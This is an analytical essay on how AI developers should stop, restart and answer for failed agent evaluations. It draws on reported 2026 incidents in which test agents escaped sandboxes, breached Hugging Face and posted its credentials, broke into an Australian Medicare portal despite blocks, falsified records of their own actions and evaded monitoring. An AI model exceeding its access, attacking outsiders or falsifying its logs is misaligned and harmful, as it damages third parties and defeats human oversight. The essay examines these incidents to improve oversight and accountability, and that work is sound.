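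OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have".

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how they must respond at each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaches of another organisation's security, all of which occurred before or during the July attack.

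When OpenAI's new monitors detect concerning activity, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule's main strength is that staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. But they could still repeat the June decision if they treated an alert as false once they had explained it, because the June responders had correctly worked out where the scan came from. OpenAI should count an alert as false only if the agent did not take the reported action or the test's written scope allowed it.

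Thirty minutes can also be too long to wait before pausing a test. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face as part of the attack. By 05:04, agents had posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board. If the first alert had come with the upload, a pause 30 minutes later would have come at 05:05, after the credentials were posted.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had tuned those monitors with the incident in mind, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle a new kind of attack. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it act, as the June alert showed.

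OpenAI is working on software to end an evaluation when nobody responds to a page within a short time, and on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

The protocol should also set out who decides to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. OpenAI described the protocol in August as future work and does not appear to have published the full text since. In September it promised that a separate framework for disclosing incidents would follow within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. That framework is about what OpenAI tells outsiders, so it may not cover who can stop a test.

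A published document would not be enough by itself. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework had a section on detecting, triaging and responding to serious incidents, yet a month later the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose pausing a test costs $60,000 in idle computers and staff time, while ignoring a real escape causes $6 million of damage on average. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. A responder who is 95% sure that an alert is false should still pause the test, because the expected damage from continuing is $300,000.

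These figures are invented, but real pauses probably vary just as widely in how much they disrupt work. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have delayed one set of results. After the breach, OpenAI held back training for weeks, which it says came at "significant cost".

Real problems may also be more common than a tired responder assumes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

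False alarms also do harm that this calculation leaves out. If ten severe alerts arrive each week and nearly all are false, research teams will press for a higher threshold and responders will start dismissing alerts too quickly.

A company can make each pause less disruptive without pausing less often. If software freezes the agents, cuts their network connections and saves their state, a false alarm may waste an hour rather than a whole batch of runs. The company should also make clear that nobody will be blamed for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise the duty engineer risks blame for stopping a test, while any harm from letting it continue would fall mostly on outsiders.

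### Four restarts compared

OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over the package service. METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval" but doesn't name a person or a role.

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. By 26 August, some research work was slowly resuming under new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold because the company first wanted more evidence from smaller experiments. OpenAI says its repairs went through its usual safety governance, which includes its standing committees, but it does not say who approved each restart.

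In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it had teams of agents attack the repaired defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed those flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

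| Restart | Evidence beforehand | Known approver |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 July | Known flaws blocked, shared credentials removed, service rebuilt | "OpenAI", with no person named |
| OpenAI, from August, in stages | New controls and smaller experiments | Not named |
| OpenAI, 1 October | Agents attacked the defences, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found | Not named |
| Anthropic, after stopping its cyber tests on 23 July | New practices for evaluations, published on 31 August | Neither the approver nor an exact date appears to be public |

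OpenAI had much better evidence in October than in July because it had looked for unknown routes to the internet as well as closing known ones. But it concluded only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There could still have been routes that were difficult to exploit, or that a monitor would notice only after an agent had used them.

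The evidence also came mostly from OpenAI. The company published its detailed account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

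### Whether the original approver should approve the restart

There are good reasons to let the executive who approved a test decide whether it restarts after being stopped. She knows why the company needs the result and what limits she set, and she is still accountable for the test. If another executive approved the restart, each could blame the other after a second failure.

A stop may show that the person who decided to run the test was wrong to do so. She may prefer to blame a faulty service rather than her own judgement, and she still needs the result. The original reviewer has a similar problem, since he would be looking for a mistake in his own review.

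The executive who approved the test can also decide whether to restart it, but a technical reviewer who had no part in the original approval should establish why the agents misbehaved and repeat the checks. The person who stopped the test should confirm that the explanation accounts for what they saw. The executive then decides, but cannot overrule the reviewer. If the executive ignored a warning, or if the test harmed outsiders, another executive of the same rank who doesn't need the result should decide instead.

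Requiring this procedure after every pause would be excessive, because the duty engineer would hesitate to stop a test if each stop led to a week of reviews. The table shows one way to match the restart procedure to the reason for the stop. Like the three approval levels, it is an illustration.

| What happened | Who stops the test | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| A severe alert that staff show to be false | The duty engineer, if she needs longer than 30 minutes to check it | The duty engineer, with a written reason that someone later samples |
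| A severe alert that nobody answers within ten minutes | Software | The duty engineer's manager, after someone has investigated |
| An agent crosses a boundary but reaches no outsider | Software or anyone who notices | The original executive, after a new reviewer agrees |
| An agent reaches an outsider's system | Software or anyone who notices, for every test that shares the setup | A different executive, after a new reviewer agrees |

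On 7 July, at least the third row would have applied. A new reviewer who asked for every earlier alert about the package service should have found the one from 27 June, and perhaps the team that had seen agents on the internet in May. Because those agents had reached the internet and used other people's credentials, she would have had grounds to move the case to the fourth row.

The first runs after a restart deserve the same caution as the first runs of a new test. OpenAI's agents reached the internet about three hours after the earliest runs that METR studied began. If OpenAI had started with a small batch of agents and had someone watch their network traffic for a day, it would have had a good chance of seeing this before launching tens of thousands.

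## Who answers after a failure

A company can stop a runaway test within minutes but take months to tell the people affected, as happened to the Australian government in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI set one of its agents to research medical spending online. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

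The damage was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. However, the agent had continued despite the portal's attempts to block it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
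|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after searching old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
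| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI had duties to prevent the breach, notify the victim and explain what had happened. The same person should not be responsible for all three.

Whoever approved the test had the duty to prevent a failure. OpenAI has not publicly named that person. Under the three-level scheme, an agent with missing safeguards and a route to the internet would have needed an executive's approval, even though its task had nothing to do with hacking.

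The duty to notify began when OpenAI found the incident, and the company then took 29 days to send an email. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Security engineers would naturally want to do both, but nobody seems to have had a deadline for sending the notification.

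Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw could still exploit it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A victim in that position depends entirely on the developer to report the breach, so the developer should send the first notice without waiting for a full explanation. In that notice, the developer only has to say which system the agent entered, when, and whom to call.

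A notification also has to reach someone who will act on it. Services Australia took about 35 hours to notice the email, which described a "security vulnerability". It later rated the incident as low impact. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, did not hear about the incident until 15 September. OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties before it fully understands an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

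Explaining a failure takes longer, and the victim may not want the explanation published. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim can reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw, but if either side can postpone publication indefinitely, other organisations can't learn from the incident.

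Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon could apologise for the company, but the published accounts don't suggest that he approved the test or decided when to send the email. The committee could therefore question OpenAI's representative without hearing from whoever made those decisions.

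If one executive held all three duties, she would have to report her own mistake to the victim and then investigate it. A company could instead require its head of incident response to notify the victim within a day, and have someone who had no part in the test explain what went wrong.

### The case for a blameless review

Anthropic says it follows blameless review, in which investigators look for the causes of a failure without deciding whom to punish. An engineer who left a route open usually knows better than anyone how it happened, but she may keep quiet if she could lose her job for telling the truth.

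American aviation rules give some protection to people who report their own mistakes. Pilots and mechanics can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

The same approach could help explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Reviewers would need to know what those staff saw, whom they told and how many other alerts they had that week. Someone on call who expected to lose their job would probably say only that they had followed procedure.

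But a blameless review can leave nobody accountable. Anthropic has not said who on its side was responsible for confirming that the network in Irregular's tests was closed. It could publish that person's role without naming or punishing any engineer. If nobody was responsible, that would also be an important finding.

Not assigning blame is also easier to defend when the people who might be hurt have agreed to it. A company can forgive an employee for damage to its own servers, but the owner of a hacked website may reasonably expect more than a description of the causes.

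### The case for naming someone in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers to account, partly because responsibility was spread across committees. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators approve each senior manager before she takes up the post, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her, but it must first prove that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

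One of the few penalties concerned a manager's reliance on a supplier. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, Sabis, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It criticised him, among other things, for not obtaining sufficient assurance that Sabis was ready.

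An AI executive who accepts an evaluator's word that a sandbox is closed is in a similar position. Under comparable rules, a regulator would ask what she had done to check that claim.

The evidence on the British regime's effects is thin. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation, published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their supervisor, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime. The small number of penalties is also hard to interpret, because managers may have become more careful, or regulators may find it too hard to prove that someone failed to take reasonable steps.

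The regime also takes up firms' time and adds paperwork, and in 2025 the British government proposed halving this administrative burden. A manager who fears a penalty may put more effort into documents that protect her than into reducing the risk. She may also refuse useful tests, as the cautious security officer did in the earlier calculation.

### Protecting the engineer and questioning the executive

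The two approaches can coexist because they mostly apply to different people. Suppose an agent in Keller's capture-the-flag test reaches a small business after the duty engineer dismisses an alert. The engineer tells the reviewers that she had already handled 30 false alarms that day. The company protects her for saying so, and the reviewers conclude that the monitor produced too many alarms for one person.

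The board then asks Keller whether she knew about the false alarms when she approved the test. If she asked about them and someone gave her the wrong figure, she probably took reasonable steps. If she never asked, the board should hold her accountable, perhaps by reducing her pay or limiting her authority to approve further tests. The configuration record would help the board decide because it shows what evidence she had.

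Protection should not cover anyone who falsified a record or concealed an intrusion. Keeping the two processes separate would also help, with the reviewers giving the board their findings about causes but not the engineer's private statements. American transport investigations are a precedent. The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident, while other bodies decide on penalties and compensation. Federal law keeps the agency's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

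An AI company can copy the British practice of naming a responsible executive, but it has no outside regulator to judge whether that executive took reasonable steps. The board has to do that, and it may be reluctant to penalise someone who delivered a valuable model on time. The law could provide some of the pressure on executives that the board may not.

### What the new AI laws require

The main AI safety rules in Europe, California and New York all require companies to report certain incidents, but they were designed mainly for disasters much larger than the Medicare breach.

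| Text | In force | First report due | Who answers inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Executives with assigned responsibilities, overseen by a board committee or independent body |
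| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company describes its own governance practices |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | Broadly as in California |

The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Of the three texts, it goes furthest in allocating responsibility. It gives ownership of severe risks to executives who run core activities such as research. An executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the work. This resembles the division between Keller and Marsh, although the code assigns responsibility for a company's severe risks in general and does not require a named approver for each test.

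It is debatable whether the European rules cover a test of an unreleased model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". A hacking exercise in a sealed sandbox seems to be exempt. Having an agent research medical spending on the live internet looks more like real-world testing, but in the Act that phrase refers to trying out a system for its intended purpose. Under the code, signatories should manage severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

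California's law clearly can apply to unreleased models, because its definition of a frontier model depends on the computing power used in training. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The difficulty is what counts as a reportable incident. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
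- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

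The Medicare breach fits none of these on the published facts. The Hugging Face intrusion might fit the last, because some agents falsified records of their own actions during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. The company could argue that the falsifications were small and did not affect the logs its monitors read.

New York's final text largely follows California's, but it sets a shorter deadline and places an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It has the same gap for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer without causing a catastrophe.

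If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare case and run from 12 August, they would have expired on 15 August in New York, 17 August in Europe (for a serious cybersecurity breach) and 27 August in California. Even California's deadline would have fallen two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But these reports go to public authorities. The owner of the system that the agent entered most needs to know, and none of the three texts requires the developer to tell them.

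Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome such a requirement. A useful rule would cover any unauthorised access to another organisation's system, however small the damage, and require notifying both that organisation and the government.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

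These three commitments roughly match the three lines of defence. They could help with test approvals if the auditor sampled configuration records and the committee limited the risk that executives may accept on behalf of outsiders. But a company could have all three and still let an engineer start a Level 3 test without anyone's signature.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reported. Blumenthal is right that the accord has no penalty of its own. It could still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely claims in public to have strong controls may face a complaint about deceptive conduct.

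The administration soon went further on reporting. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The next day, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said notification and remediation were mandatory for all AI companies, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force's statement did not specify a penalty or means of enforcement.

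About a week later, Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, still said only that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that refused to report would therefore risk the government's displeasure, but it is unclear which law it would break. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If the 120 days run from the task force's announcement on 4 October, its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

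Two days before Anthropic disclosed the visa case, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected such activity. The last visa applications were more than five weeks old when Anthropic told the State Department. The press accounts don't give the date Anthropic discovered them, so it may have met the standard Orr described. If it did, the notice still came late after the event, and only better monitoring could have made it much earlier.

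### Negligence when nobody gave the order

OpenAI could be liable for negligence even though nobody there told the agent to break into the Medicare portal. A victim would generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a network probe costs $2,000 in staff time and would remove a 0.1% chance of a $6 million accident. The expected harm is $6,000, so a company that skipped the probe would be negligent.

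The formula includes all the harm to strangers, whereas the approver in the earlier example felt only a tenth of it. Liability can correct her incentives only if victims find out and can sue. If one victim in four recovers damages, the company expects to pay $1.5 million for a $6 million accident. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the intrusions. A duty to notify victims is therefore needed both to make liability work and to fix the flaw.

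Victims face other obstacles. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to award negligence damages for financial losses when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The owner of a hacked website might spend weeks of staff time on repairs and receive no compensation. Services Australia's losses also seem small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

Before July 2026, a developer could argue that it couldn't have foreseen such an accident because no one had seen agents break out of a test and attack another organisation on this scale. After the disclosures of that summer, this argument is much weaker. The practices that Anthropic and the US agencies have published are voluntary, but they may also help a court decide what a careful developer would do.

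Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants Congress to make developers liable. At a hearing on 30 September he compared AI agents to faulty products whose makers must pay for the harm they cause. The bill he outlined that week would apply when a company designs its agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The bill might therefore do less for civil claims than Hawley's speech suggests, unless it also removed obstacles such as the rule on financial losses.

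The comparison with products also fits testing poorly, because an unreleased model is not on sale and the person it harms has bought nothing from the developer. A law meant to cover tests would have to include them explicitly.

### Whether the company committed a computer crime

Liability under hacking laws usually depends on intention. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation. The comparable Australian offence requires a person to intend to cause access to restricted data and to know that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, so a prosecutor would have to show that the people who ran the test, or the company itself, had the intention.

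In a capture-the-flag test, the staff intend the agent to break into only the practice machine. In the Medicare case, the staff wanted only an answer about medical spending. It would be hard to prove from either fact alone that they intended an attack on a stranger.

Australian federal law also lets prosecutors establish intention or knowledge by showing that a company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A company that kept running the same setup after repeatedly seeing its agents enter other people's systems would be more exposed to liability than one surprised by a first incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, almost two months after it happened, so it could plausibly say it did not know at the time. In October, the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

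American officials want a more direct rule. Hawley's proposal would let prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes and does not build reasonable safeguards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. His rule would cover a capture-the-flag exercise but perhaps not the Medicare case, where the instructions had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

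A victim in the United States can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually after losing at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. The rule on financial losses would not apply, but the victim would still have to prove intent.

### The inquiries as of December 2026

In September, senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. Hawley asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Blumenthal demanded answers from Altman on 9 September (U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). OpenAI's answers do not appear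 to be public.

Hawley's hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do next. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, which changes who can force a company to answer. Blumenthal is due to become chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and has already threatened other companies with subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. Major companies ignored or failed to satisfy earlier requests for documents in other investigations, so subpoena power could matter a great deal here.

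Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Homeland Security Committee, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The immediate reason is a government report on how the public could misuse chatbots. Test safety is a different subject, and the hearing may not cover who approved the July evaluations.

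The FTC already has the power to compel evidence. It began its investigation in the summer and sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath, which could show who approved particular tests. By December it did not appear to have announced findings or brought a case over the incidents.

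The FTC's legal powers only partly fit the problem. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that protected consumers' data poorly. A suit over a false claim that tests run in secure environments would be fairly ordinary. A suit over an attack on another business would be less ordinary, because the FTC would have to connect the attack to an injury to consumers.

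When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September, he said developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release. He did not have to prove that claim to issue the subpoena, but a court may eventually have to rule on it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

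Official inquiries can compel evidence but may take years. Anthropic has invited an outside investigator, METR, to examine its cyber incidents, and the two had signed an agreement by 9 September. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic says the agreement covers all four incidents and includes transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred. METR can also speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers would have access to internal systems similar to that of employees.

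METR's access at Anthropic is much better than the six days that three researchers had at OpenAI. Interviews are particularly important because a transcript shows what the model did but not who was supposed to check the network. Anthropic's announcement describes the access in more detail than the questions METR will try to answer. An investigation limited to the models' behaviour would explain little about how the tests were approved.

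An eight-week term that began on 9 September would have ended around 4 November. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered the speed of AI development and was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of December, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents.

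### Who pays, and who can cut the report

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure and bill usage. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

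METR avoids the most obvious pressure on an investigator by refusing payment, but it still needs each company's cooperation and could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. To reduce this pressure, a company could commit in advance to a fixed term that it cannot end early, with enough computing power for the whole investigation.

Redactions are the other weak point. Anthropic's cuts to the November report prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of how fast development was accelerating. In an incident report, the most embarrassing facts, such as an internal message in which someone decides not to check a network, may also be confidential.

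An agreement could let the company remove secrets from the public version of the report, while the investigator gives the full report to the board committee and any regulator with the authority to ask for it. The public version would mark and explain each cut. At least one reader outside management could then tell whether a cut had concealed a bad decision.

An investigator's promise of confidentiality also has limits. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation extends to METR. If the agency demands METR's notes, what staff said freely during a review may be used in a legal case. That might help the FTC establish who was responsible, but it could make the next group of employees less willing to talk. Congress could protect such interviews as it protects some aviation reports, while leaving the company's own records open to regulators.

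### Evaluators who are there before the failure

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's work on the speed of development began earlier and is separate from that promise.

An embedded evaluator could read the configuration record before a test, attend the discussion of a doubtful setup and see whether an executive respected the reviewer's veto. An investigator who arrives afterwards has to reconstruct this from messages and memories. In the Medicare case, an evaluator who saw the August record could have asked on the first day whether anybody had told Australia.

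That would help only if she could act on the answer. Her contract should let her take an unresolved warning to the board and, if a company fails to notify a victim by the deadline, contact the victim herself. Without that right, she could know about an intrusion for 29 days and be bound to keep it secret.

The longer an embedded evaluator works inside a company, the more she may come to share its view of which risks are normal. She may also have seen the setup that later failed and raised no objection. So a different outside investigator should examine the failure and ask her what she knew.
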